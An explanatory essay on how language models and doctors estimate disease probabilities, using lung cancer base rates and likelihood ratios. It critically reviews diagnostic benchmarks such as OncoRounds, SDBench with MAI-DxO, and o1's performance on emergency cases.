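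Smoking makes a bigger difference. In *Cancer incidence and competing mortality risk following 15 presenting symptoms* (2024), Barclay, Renzi and colleagues found that men who had ever smoked were diagnosed with lung cancer at four times the rate of men who had not, after adjusting for age and symptoms. About 64% of the patients in their English records had smoked. If both figures held for patients with a cough, an average risk of 0.4% would mean about 0.14% for those who had never smoked and 0.55% for those who had. A heavy smoker's risk would be higher still. Without a patient's smoking history, a model can therefore give the correct average risk and still be far from that patient's risk.

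The base rate also rises when doctors or patients select who gets a test. *Estimating lung cancer risk from chest X-ray and symptoms* (Bradley, Hatton and colleagues, 2020) followed up 8,996 chest X-rays from a service in Leeds that let people over 50 with certain symptoms request one without seeing a doctor. For 1.3% of the X-rays, lung cancer was diagnosed within a year. Most of these people had more than one symptom, and they may have been more worried than the average patient with a cough. *The incidence of lung cancer amongst primary care chest radiograph referrals* reports a similar figure in national data, 1.4% within two years.

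The Leeds X-rays were abnormal in 75.4% of the people who had cancer and 9.8% of those who did not. An abnormal result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 7.7, and a clear result has one of 0.27. The table applies these ratios to three base rates.

| Starting point | Chance of lung cancer | After loss of appetite | After an abnormal X-ray | After a clear X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough, family practice | 0.4% | 2% | 3% | 0.1% |
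| Requested an X-ray in Leeds | 1.3% | 6% | 9% | 0.35% |
| Exam-like | 25% | 63% | 72% | 8% |

A model using the exam-like base rate would estimate a higher chance of lung cancer in a patient with a clear X-ray (8%) than it should for an ordinary patient with an abnormal one (3%). Even 3% is not negligible for a diagnosis that must not be missed, and English guidelines call for urgent referral at that level. Lung cancer should therefore be on the list of possible diagnoses from the start, but not at the top.

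### Findings change their meaning in early disease

The table assumes that each finding has the same likelihood ratio in every group of patients. In 1978, David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein pointed out that this is often untrue, a problem called the spectrum effect. A test may look accurate in a study that compares very sick patients with healthy people, then do worse among patients who have mild disease or other illnesses that resemble it.

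Studies can overstate how well a symptom or X-ray finding identifies cancer at a first visit, for two reasons. Advanced cancers produce more symptoms and larger shadows on an X-ray, so findings are more common among people with late disease. And while few healthy volunteers have a cough, many patients in a family doctor's waiting room do, so a cough is much weaker evidence of cancer there than a study of volunteers would suggest.

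The Leeds data show how much the stage of disease could matter. Of the 114 people diagnosed with lung cancer within a year, 86 (75%) had had an abnormal X-ray. Of the 40 diagnosed during the second year, only 11 (28%) had. The cancers diagnosed later were presumably smaller at the time of the X-ray, although some may not have existed yet.

For the same reason, the absence of a symptom is only weakly reassuring early on. Only 27% of the lung cancer patients in Exeter had weight loss in their records before diagnosis. According to Okoli and colleagues, the absence of weight loss had a likelihood ratio of 0.76, which would lower a 0.4% chance of cancer only to 0.3%. A model that learned about lung cancer from descriptions of advanced cases might lower its estimate much more when a patient hasn't lost weight.

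Likelihood ratios vary even among studies in family practice. The ratio for coughing up blood was 13 or 14 in two of the studies reviewed by Okoli and colleagues, and above 100 in a third. They attribute variation between studies partly to study design and to how readily doctors recorded a symptom. A model's estimate should come with a range, because the published evidence rarely supports an exact number.

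### What exams and published cases teach about frequency

Published cases, like exam questions, are a poor guide to how often diseases occur, because journals have good reason to choose unusual ones. Since the 1950s, researchers have tested diagnostic software on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave 143 of these cases to o1-preview, and its list of possible diagnoses included the right one 78% of the time. One of the paper's examples is Langerhans-cell histiocytosis of the lung and liver, which many family doctors will never see.

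To do well on such cases, a model needs to think of rare diseases readily. That habit could cause false alarms in a clinic. Hamilton estimates that a full-time family doctor has about one patient a year who is diagnosed with lung cancer, but sees a patient with a symptom that could mean cancer almost every day.

Training text could distort a model's base rates in the same way, since people write more about a striking disease than about a cough that went away. Cross-Care, a benchmark published in 2024, compared actual US disease rates in different demographic groups with the associations in training text and in language models. The models' associations differed substantially from the real rates. But the benchmark concerned differences between groups and tested models that are now old, so it doesn't show whether current models overestimate cancer in patients with a cough.

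Exam scores are unlikely to reveal a wrong base rate, because a full vignette usually contains enough evidence to outweigh it. Coughing up blood, weight loss and an abnormal X-ray have likelihood ratios of about 13, 6 and 8. If these findings were independent, they would multiply the odds of lung cancer by about 600. A model that started with a base rate of 0.4% would end at about 71%, and one that started with 25% would end above 99%. Both would choose lung cancer and be marked correct. With only a cough and a poor appetite as evidence, the first model's estimate would be 2% and the second's 63%.

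### Sticking with the common disease

Models can also make the opposite error and favour a common disease when specific clues suggest a rare one. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Guo, 2026) looked for this error in Doubao 1.5, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K1.5 and Leftdoctor GPT 3.5. The study came out in August 2026, but these models date from early 2025 or before.

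The 56 cases were split evenly between chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and relapsing polychondritis, a rare autoimmune disease that inflames cartilage and can affect several organs. Each model first received the patient's history and ranked three possible diagnoses. It then received the examination and test results and gave a final diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses, range across the four models | COPD | Relapsing polychondritis |
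|---|---|---|
| First choice, from the history | 82–89% | 7–36% |
| Final diagnosis | 82–93% | 25–79% |

The low first-choice score for the rare disease may not be a fault. If the history fits both a common disease and a very rare one, a good doctor will usually rank the common one first. The test had equal numbers of cases of each, so it penalised models for using realistic base rates.

The models got 55 of the 112 final diagnoses of relapsing polychondritis wrong, and the researchers traced these wrong diagnoses to 61 errors. In only nine of those errors, a model identified clues to the rare disease but still chose a common one. Kimi and Leftdoctor GPT each made four of these nine errors, Doubao made one and DeepSeek made none.

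A more frequent error, with 21 instances, was ignoring negative evidence, such as a normal test result that counted against the chosen diagnosis. In terms of Bayes' rule, the model failed to apply a likelihood ratio below 1, which can leave a common disease at the top of the list even if the model's base rates are correct. The study shows that some models favour common diseases too strongly, but it attributes most of their mistakes to how they handled the findings.

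### How well do doctors estimate probabilities?

Doctors do badly on such estimates too. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 US primary care practitioners in 2018 and 2019 for *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*. Just over half were residents, and the rest were fully trained physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

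The survey described four patients. For each one, participants estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative result. An expert panel worked out the correct ranges from published studies. The patients were:

- a 35-year-old smoker with five days of cough, fever and breathlessness, who might have pneumonia
- a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or special risk factors, who was due for a mammogram
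- a 43-year-old woman with unusual chest pain and a normal heart tracing, who might have too little blood flow to the heart
- a 65-year-old man with smelly urine but no pain or difficulty urinating, who might have a urinary tract infection

Participants' median estimates were too high in every case, before and after testing. They put the chance of pneumonia at 80% before the X-ray, when the evidence supported 25–42%. After a clear X-ray they still put it at 50%, and 72.5% of them would have prescribed antibiotics. Experience did not help much, since fully trained physicians gave a median of 85% before the X-ray and residents gave 80%.

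Morgan and colleagues attribute most of the error to base rates that were too high, but participants also misjudged some test results. They treated a positive exercise stress test as if it had a likelihood ratio of 21, when the evidence supports 2.0 to 2.7. A negative mammogram did not change the typical estimate of the probability of breast cancer.

Answers to a purely mathematical question were no more accurate. The question described a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but gives a false positive in 5% of healthy people. The median answer for the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease was 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, because among 1,000 people, one would have a true positive result and about 50 would have false ones.

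The results are similar outside the United States. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 family doctors in Istanbul overestimated the probability of disease in all six scenarios. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that such overestimates can lead doctors to accept a false positive result and miss the real cause of the symptoms, so a wrong base rate can cause premature closure.

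### GPT-4 and o1-preview on the same patients

Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview each of Morgan's four scenarios 100 times and compared its answers with GPT-4's from an earlier study. The table shows the median estimates in per cent.

| Scenario | Evidence | Clinicians | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before X-ray | 25–42 | 80 | 72 | 70 |
| After a positive result | 46–65 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
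| After a negative result | 10–19 | 50 | 25 | 29 |
| Breast cancer, before mammogram | 0.2–0.3 | 5 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| After a positive result | 3–9 | 50 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| After a negative result | under 0.05 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Heart blood flow, before stress test | 1–4.4 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 |
| After a positive result | 2–11 | 70 | 69 | 11 |
| After a negative result | 0.4–2.5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Urinary infection, before culture | 0–1 | 20 | 26 | 15 |
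| After a positive result | 0–8.3 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| After a negative result | 0–0.1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Both models' pretest estimates had a smaller average error than the clinicians' in all four scenarios. A presentation published by the National Academies describes GPT-4's results as evidence of "emergent probabilistic reasoning". That claim seems too strong for four scenarios, especially given the mistakes in them.

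The models did best on breast cancer, where o1-preview's starting estimate was within the range and GPT-4's was about one percentage point too high. Screening statistics for breast cancer are easy to find in print, so a model may recall them without much reasoning. Pneumonia is closer to an undifferentiated case, because the patient arrives with new symptoms and the doctor has to judge what they mean. Both models gave starting estimates of 70% or more for pneumonia. However, they did well on chest pain, which is also a new complaint, so new symptoms alone don't explain the difference.

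The medians also show that the models sometimes raised their estimates too much after a positive test. GPT-4 started with a reasonable 2.5% for the chest pain patient but went up to 69% after a positive stress test. This implies a likelihood ratio of about 86, far above the 2.0 to 2.7 that the evidence supports. The ratio for o1-preview was about 2.3, which is within that range. For a positive chest X-ray, both models' estimates imply a ratio of 7 or 8, but the evidence supports 2.6. These overestimates resemble the extreme answers that McCoy and colleagues saw in script concordance tests.

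The urinary infection scenario is a less fair test of probability estimates. The patient had no typical symptoms, so Morgan and colleagues counted bacteria in his urine as harmless colonisation, not infection. A clinician or model that answered 90% after a positive culture may have correctly estimated the probability of bacteria but overlooked the difference between colonisation and infection. That mistake still matters, because 71% of the clinicians would have given him antibiotics.

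The models may also have seen the answers in training, since the survey results appeared in 2021 and o1-preview's training data run to October 2023. But if o1-preview had memorised the results, it should not have been so far off on pneumonia.

Consistent answers can also be inaccurate. The middle half of o1-preview's 100 estimates for pneumonia lay between 60% and 70%, a narrower range than the clinicians' 75–90%. A user who asked repeatedly would get similar answers and might trust them more, but nearly all of them were probably too high. The strongest models of December 2026 are several generations newer and may well do better, but that needs testing on patients with new symptoms, not only on well-known screening statistics.

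### Next-word probability is not disease probability

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. We might use these probabilities to estimate how likely a disease is. For example, we could ask whether the man with the cough has lung cancer, offer "A. Yes" and "B. No", and read off the probability the model gives to A.

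The probability a model assigns to an answer describes which letter is likely to come next in the text. It can change with the wording of the question or with whether "Yes" is listed first. A doctor needs to know the share of similar patients who have the disease. Training a model to predict text doesn't make its probability equal that share, because the text is not a random sample of patients.

Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested the idea on records from 660 hospital patients, of whom 43% had sepsis, 16% an irregular heartbeat and 11% heart failure. They gave two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B, a description of each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results, then asked each model a yes-or-no question like the one above.

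The probability of "Yes" fell between 0.323 and 0.337 for every patient and disease, so it could not separate patients with the disease from those without it. The AUROC, the standard measure of that ability, averaged 49.9, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

A constant answer of about 33% can look fairly well calibrated if the disease is common. It is about 10 points too low for sepsis and 22 points too high for heart failure. For lung cancer in patients with a cough, it would be about 80 times too high. Calibration tests should therefore include conditions with very different base rates.

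Gao and colleagues also asked the models to state a percentage in their answers, as the studies of GPT-4 and o1-preview had done. This worked no better, and the average AUROC was 50.9. But both models were much weaker than the best of their time, and they had to interpret long lists of laboratory values without the patient's complaint or history. The result is better evidence against using token probabilities than against asking a stronger model for an estimate.

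The models encoded some useful information about the patients. When Gao and colleagues trained a conventional statistical classifier on the models' internal representations and the patients' actual diagnoses, it predicted sepsis almost as well as a classifier trained on the original data. Unlike the language models, the classifier had a record of how often patients with similar results turned out to have the disease.

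## Do models ask for the information they lack?

A base rate gives only a starting estimate, and much of the information that improves it comes from talking to the patient. In 1975, Hampton and colleagues studied 80 new patients at a British medical outpatient clinic. The doctors wrote down a diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history, and again after the physical examination and after laboratory tests. For 66 of the 80 patients, the first diagnosis matched the one eventually accepted. Peterson and colleagues found much the same in the United States in 1992, with 61 of 80 patients. In that study, the examination and tests mostly raised the doctors' confidence in the correct diagnosis, from an average of 7.1 out of 10 after the history to 9.3 after the tests. Hampton's patients had already seen a family doctor, so doctors may be able to diagnose fewer cases from the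 history at a first visit.

A language model can take a history in text, so it could in principle ask for the information it lacks. In simulations, some models stop asking questions too early, while others order expensive tests when a simple question would do. But Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system built to choose its own questions and tests, has correctly diagnosed difficult simulated cases more than twice as often as generalist doctors.

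### What a question is worth

A question helps with a decision only if some answer would change what the doctor does. Pauker and Kassirer made this precise for tests in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980). If the probability of a disease is below a lower threshold, called the test threshold, the doctor should neither test for it nor treat it. If the probability is above a higher threshold, the doctor should treat without waiting for a test. Testing makes sense only between the two thresholds.

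For the man with the four-week cough, take the decision whether to order a chest X-ray. Suppose that missing a lung cancer costs 100 units of harm and an X-ray costs 1, which covers money, radiation and false alarms. A cancer patient who is X-rayed still loses 20 on average, because X-rays miss some cancers and treatment often fails. If *p* is the probability of cancer, the expected loss is 100*p* without an X-ray and 1 + 20*p* with one. The X-ray pays when

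1 + 20*p* < 100*p*

or when *p* is above 1/80, which is 1.25%. At a base rate of 0.4%, the doctor should not order it yet.

Now suppose the doctor can first ask about a symptom that 50% of lung cancer patients have, along with 10% of other patients. Of 10,000 patients like this man, 40 have cancer. If the doctor doesn't ask, nobody gets an X-ray and the total loss is 4,000. If the doctor does ask, 20 patients with cancer and 996 without it say yes. Their chance of cancer is now about 2%, so all 1,016 get an X-ray. The loss is 1,016 for the X-rays, 400 for the 20 cancer patients who get an X-ray, and 2,000 for the 20 who don't. The total is 3,416, so asking reduces the loss by 584 units, or about 0.06 per patient.

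The same question can be worth more, or nothing, depending on the base rate:

| Chance of cancer before asking | Decision without asking | Chance after a yes | Chance after a no | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14% (never smoked) | No X-ray | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.4% (cough, family practice) | No X-ray | 2% | 0.2% | 0.06 |
| 1.3% (requested an X-ray in Leeds) | X-ray | 6% | 0.7% | 0.37 |
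| 25% (exam-like) | X-ray | 63% | 16% | 0 |

At 25%, the doctor would order the X-ray whatever the answer, so there is no point in asking. A wrong base rate can therefore distort the estimate and also remove the reason to ask. A model that had learned exam-like base rates would order the X-ray without asking, which would be the right choice if its estimate were correct.

The value of the question depends on the losses, which are invented. If the threshold were 3%, the level at which English guidelines recommend urgent referral, the man with the cough would still be below it after answering yes, and the question by itself would have no value.

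Judging questions one at a time can also be misleading. By the estimates in the previous section, the man's risk is about 0.55% if he has ever smoked and 0.14% if he hasn't. Both are below 1.25%, so the answer alone would not change the decision, and a model that judged the smoking question by itself at the start would give it no value. But if he has the symptom, he should get an X-ray only if he has ever smoked, because his chance of cancer is then 2.7%, compared with 0.7% if he hasn't. If the symptom is equally informative in both groups, the two questions together are worth about 0.075 per patient, compared with 0.058 for the symptom question alone.

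### The first interactive tests

In about 2024, researchers started building tests of whether language models ask the right questions, and the first results were poor. AgentClinic turned exam cases into conversations with simulated patients. Models that excelled on MedQA did badly when they had to gather the facts through dialogue, as Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) recount in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*. MediQ hid most of the facts in exam-style questions and let models ask for them, but simply telling the models to ask questions made their answers worse.

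In CRAFT-MD, published in 2025, GPT-4 became much less accurate when it lost the answer options, and again when it had to ask for information. It was right 82% of the time when it had a complete vignette and a list of answers, and just under 50% when it had the vignette without the list. When it had to interview a simulated patient and had no list, it was right 26% of the time.

Hager and colleagues (2024) tested models based on Meta's Llama 2 with the records of 2,400 real emergency patients, each of whom had one of four common abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis. The models diagnosed these patients less accurately than doctors did and often failed to order the examinations and tests that guidelines call for. All the models in these early studies are now several generations old.

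### Twenty blood-cancer cases

Braitsch and colleagues tested 32 newer models on OncoRounds, a benchmark of 20 new blood cancer cases that a haematologist wrote so models could not have memorised them. Each case has three rounds: an outpatient visit, a hospital stay with scans and biopsies, and a last round in which genetic results become available. At each turn, the model either requests one piece of information or commits to a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. The score is the average accuracy of the diagnosis, alternatives and plan, with half marks for partly correct answers.

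Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, did best with 68.1%, and Llama 3.3 70B did worst with 40.2%. Every model scored lowest on the differential diagnosis, where the average was 43.6%, compared with 66.6% for the diagnosis itself.

The models made fewer requests as the case went on, averaging 7.5 in the first round, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third. Several models made just one or two requests in that round before answering, so they never obtained genetic results that help determine the treatment.

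Models that obtained more of the information also scored higher (correlation 0.69). Braitsch and colleagues conclude from this that the main limitation is a failure to seek information, not a lack of medical knowledge. A correlation across models can't establish that, because a stronger model may request more information and also have more medical knowledge. A better test would give each model the results it had not requested and measure how much its score improved.

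It is also hard to say how much the models should have asked for. The measure counts every available item, needed or not, so it rewards thoroughness, as the old paper simulations did. No doctors took the test, so there is no human figure to compare with 26%. The set-up may also have discouraged questions. About 41% of requests did not directly produce information, because they were invalid, came too early or needed redirecting. The benchmark also cancelled a case after too many wrong requests.

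The study's evidence that models stick to early mistakes also needs careful interpretation. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were not fully correct, 212 (66%) were still not fully correct in the last round. But by then, a fully correct answer also had to include the genetic subtype and other details. A model could move from the wrong disease to the right one and still not be fully correct. The share of completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17.0% in the first round to 11.6% in the last.

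In one case, models correctly diagnosed myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disease that can turn into leukaemia, and later correctly changed their answer to acute myeloid leukaemia. They lost marks because they did not give the complete classification, so their record looks like a decline even though they had followed the evidence. The paper also reports that wrong diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate of correct ones, but its own counts give 66% for wrong diagnoses and 49% for correct ones, or about 1.3 times the rate.

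Some models seemed to have trouble correcting themselves. Qwen3 Next 80B recovered from only one of its 14 early errors, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 recovered from all six of its own.

Braitsch and colleagues compare the models' mistakes to the biases of inexperienced doctors. They used Claude Opus 4.6, itself one of the models tested, to label errors in 1,008 written records of reasoning from 17 models. It labelled 93 errors in 89 records, most often premature closure, anchoring (fixating on a first impression) and search satisficing (ending the search after finding one plausible explanation). More than 90% of the records had no label, but the labels were not meant to cover incomplete work-ups, which the benchmark measured in other ways. Bias labels are also unreliable in general. Zwaan and colleagues found that physicians' agreement on them was near chance.

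The patients in OncoRounds had relapsed or otherwise complicated blood cancers, so they were far from undifferentiated cases. The benchmark withheld their detailed treatment history until the last round to avoid giving away the answer, but a real doctor would usually learn at the start that a patient had been treated for leukaemia before. The results are better evidence of how models manage a long specialist work-up than of what they would ask a patient with an undiagnosed cough.

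### Losing track over many turns

Part of the decline in OncoRounds may be unrelated to medicine. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues took complete instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving maths problems, split them into pieces and revealed one piece per turn. Performance fell by an average of 39% across 15 models. When the same pieces arrived together in one message, the models did nearly as well as with the original instructions, so splitting the instructions did not itself cause the drop. The models tended to guess missing details, give a full answer too early and then build on it even after new facts contradicted it.

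This resembles premature closure, and doctors also learn facts one at a time when they interview patients. However, none of the tasks were medical, and the models date from early 2025 or before. The simulated user also kept supplying facts whether or not the model asked for them, so the study measured how models use facts that arrive gradually, not whether they seek them.

Braitsch and colleagues suggest that the number of turns and the length of the accumulated text both worsened the models' performance in the last round, when the record of a case could exceed 10,000 tokens. Length seems the less plausible explanation, because the models of 2026 can handle much longer texts. If the number of turns is the problem, restating all the known facts before each decision might help, although repeating earlier facts recovered only part of the loss in Laban's experiments.

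### Microsoft's sequential benchmark

Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) lets the model choose its questions and also puts a price on the tests it orders. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) introduced it in the preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, and *Science* published a new version on October 22, 2026. Both versions use 304 difficult hospital cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

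Each case begins with two or three sentences. In one, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat, and with swelling and bleeding near a tonsil. Antimicrobial drugs haven't helped. The model or doctor can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single final diagnosis.

A second language model, called the gatekeeper (OpenAI's o4-mini in the preprint), holds the full case and reveals a finding only when asked for it. It refuses vague requests and does not interpret results. In early trials it answered "Not Available" when the published case lacked a result, but people could infer from this that they were on the wrong track. It now generates a realistic result that fits the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possibly problematic and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

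The gatekeeper still makes the task easier than a real interview. It answers in clinical language from a complete file, while a real patient may forget when the cough began or be too embarrassed to mention a symptom. The test results it invents may also contain fewer of the harmless abnormalities that sometimes mislead doctors in practice.

A third model, OpenAI's o3 in the preprint, scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct. Each visit costs $300, and each test is charged separately, mostly at prices from a large US health system's 2023 list. A visit can include any number of questions and ends when the doctor or model orders a test. Extra questions during a visit are therefore free, and by the earlier calculation each is worth asking if it could change a decision.

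The preprint compared models with 21 generalist doctors from the United States and Britain, 17 of them in primary care. The doctors had a median of 12 years' experience, and asked an average of 6.6 questions and ordered an average of 7.2 tests per case.

| Who made the diagnosis (2025 preprint) | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist doctors, without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
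| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors saw only the 56 most recent cases, on which the AI systems tended to do slightly better than on the full set. Nori and colleagues told the doctors not to use search engines or other online sources, partly because the answers are on the internet. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that such restrictions, which also kept doctors from their textbooks, made the test unlike clinical practice.

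The *Science* version addresses that objection. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO got 83% of the difficult cases right, while doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. References thus narrowed the gap from 61 to 47 percentage points. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) confirms that the doctors could use the internet. Neither report names the language model behind the new results.

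Even with references, a generalist working alone is an odd comparison for these cases, because a family doctor who suspected a rare cancer would refer the patient to a specialist. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) also notes that the doctors were not a team of specialists, who often work together on cases this difficult.

The new version also adds more ordinary cases from emergency departments. Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain on the benchmark's web page, *SDBench*, that these come from anonymised hospital records. EconoTimes reports that MAI-DxO scored 80% on them and doctors scored 47%. The gap is smaller than on the journal cases, which suggests that part of MAI-DxO's lead there came from knowing about rare diseases. A 33-point lead on more typical cases is still large, but patients in hospital records are sicker than most people who see a family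 doctor about a cough.

### Does scaffolding close the gap?

MAI-DxO is scaffolding, meaning software that organises how a model works without retraining it. A single language model plays a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second picks the tests that would best tell them apart. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to poor-value tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. The panel then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

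Nori and colleagues found that this scaffolding raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies, and that weaker models gained the most. The strongest model, o3, could already gather enough information to solve most of the cases without it. Scaffolding raised o3's accuracy only from 78.6% to 81.9%, which was not statistically significant, but cut costs by 40%.

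The researchers describe a patient who was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal and had secretly drunk hand sanitiser. Plain o3 treated antibiotic poisoning as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO included poisoning in hospital among the possibilities from the start and asked about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted to drinking it and a blood test confirmed it, at a total cost of $795. This is a single chosen case, but it shows that a free question can be more useful than a scan.

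The savings may overstate what the panel itself contributes, because some of them might come simply from telling o3 that tests cost money. The plain models were instructed to ask enough questions and request enough tests to reach a diagnosis, with no mention of cost. To know how much the panel adds, researchers would have to compare MAI-DxO with a plain model given the same budget instructions.

Other scaffolds have also helped. Braitsch and colleagues cite a study by Ke and colleagues in which accuracy on difficult cases rose from 0% to 76% when several AI agents discussed them and one acted as devil's advocate. The starting score of zero suggests that the first answer was bound to be wrong in these cases, so the gain on ordinary cases would be much smaller. Braitsch's own study gave all 32 models the same prompts and no special scaffolding, and some of the models' early stopping might be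 just as easy to fix.

Plain models ask for too little in OncoRounds, but o3 spent 2.6 times as much as the doctors in SDBench. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) summarises another study, of 200 cases, in which the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those of physicians. Some of the difference between OncoRounds and SDBench is probably due to their set-up, because OncoRounds allows one request per turn and penalises bad requests, whereas SDBench lets a model order several tests at once. A model that asks for too little in one benchmark may therefore order too much in another, so neither result shows a fixed tendency.

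Both patterns could arise because models misjudge the value of information. Nori and colleagues noticed that plain o3 ordered tests that were reasonable for the diseases it was considering, rather than the tests that would reduce its uncertainty most per dollar. The value-of-a-question calculation suggests one possible cause. If a model overestimates the chance of a serious disease, it will calculate little benefit from asking questions before ordering the scan. Nobody seems to have checked this directly, but a simple test would be to have a model state its probabilities before each request and see whether overestimates lead to skipped questions.

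Asking good questions also depends on medical knowledge. In the preprint, GPT-4o spent slightly less per case than the doctors and was right more than twice as often, so buying more information cannot explain its lead. It probably considered rare diseases that the generalists did not, and so could look for evidence of them. The weaker models considered fewer diseases and never ordered the tests that would have revealed the right one. This fits Norman's view that diagnosis depends on access to the right knowledge.

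Having to ask for information may no longer reduce a strong model's accuracy much on cases of this kind. When Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview complete cases from the same journal series, its list of possible diagnoses included the right one 78% of the time. The newer o3 started with two or three sentences and had to ask for the rest, and its single diagnosis was right 78.6% of the time. This is only a rough comparison because the models, cases and scoring all differ, but it doesn't suggest the sharp drop in accuracy that CRAFT-MD found with GPT-4.

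The difficult cases cannot show whether a model stops testing when it should. As Nori and colleagues acknowledge, none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the benchmark could not measure false alarms. A model that kept testing until it found something serious would be charged for the extra tests but would never be wrong to suspect a disease. In a family practice, where most coughs clear up by themselves, the same approach would send many people for scans they don't need.

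## How do models do with real patients at first contact?

Studies with real patients include some of the best results for AI in early diagnosis. At a Boston hospital, OpenAI's o1 named the right disease more often than two experienced doctors when all three had only the nurse's notes from the patient's arrival. But when members of the public used chatbots to diagnose written cases, they named fewer of the relevant conditions than people who used a search engine or their own knowledge.

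### Emergency patients, from arrival to admission

The o1 result comes from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026), the final version of the preprint that compared o1-preview's probability estimates with clinicians'. For this experiment, the researchers used 76 real cases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and stopped each case at three points: triage, when a nurse decides how soon a doctor should see the patient; the emergency doctor's assessment; and admission to a ward or intensive care.

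At each point, o1 (released in December 2024), the older GPT-4o and two fully trained internists each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians then scored the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing their source. The table shows how often a list scored 4 or 5, which meant it contained the exact diagnosis or something very close.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
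| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right in nine more cases than the stronger doctor and 13 more than the other. By admission, its lead had shrunk to two cases over the stronger doctor and nine over the other. Its lead over the weaker doctor was slightly larger at the second stage, at 15 cases, so Brodeur and colleagues' statement that the gap was widest at triage is true only for the stronger doctor. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages.

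Unlike the staged vignettes from the MSD Manual, this experiment used the same question at every stage and tested doctors as well as models. With only the triage notes, o1 scored 14.5 points lower than it did at admission, while the doctors scored 23.7 and 19.7 points lower. Missing information therefore lowered o1's score less than the doctors' scores, which is evidence against the idea that models diagnose well only when a case is complete.

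The later notes helped everyone by including the treating doctors' own assessments, so part of the improvement between triage and admission may come from reading their conclusions. The triage notes are a better test of independent diagnosis, although they also included a presumptive one.

### Who was in the emergency sample

In the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues explain that they drew these cases at random from two weeks of emergency patients who were admitted to a general medical ward or medical intensive care. The sample therefore excluded anyone who was sent home. It could have included the man with the four-week cough only if a doctor had found him ill enough to admit.

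This selection makes serious disease much more common in the sample than it is among all patients who walk in. Like SDBench's difficult cases, the sample therefore provides little evidence about false alarms, and it doesn't show how o1 would do in a family practice.

Staff had also gathered the facts, so o1 did not have to decide what to ask. At triage, it received the patient's age, sex, main complaint, vital signs, means of arrival and urgency rating, along with the nurse's note. The two doctors could not ask questions either, and they could not see whether the patient looked ill, which a doctor on duty would notice at once. They were internists, not emergency physicians, and two people are too few to represent the profession.

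The grading was careful but not very precise. The two graders had also decided each patient's final diagnosis after reading the whole record, including follow-up visits. Before discussing their disagreements, they gave the same score to only 54% of the lists. Bias towards humans or models is unlikely, since one grader could not tell which had written the list in 84% of cases, and the other in 94%.

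### Diagnoses that must not be missed

A list of possible diagnoses can include the right one and still omit a dangerous alternative that the doctor ought to rule out. Brodeur and colleagues checked for such omissions separately, using virtual patients from a teaching programme run by the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An earlier study had identified cannot-miss diagnoses in 18 of the cases. Using only what was known at the start of each case, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of them.

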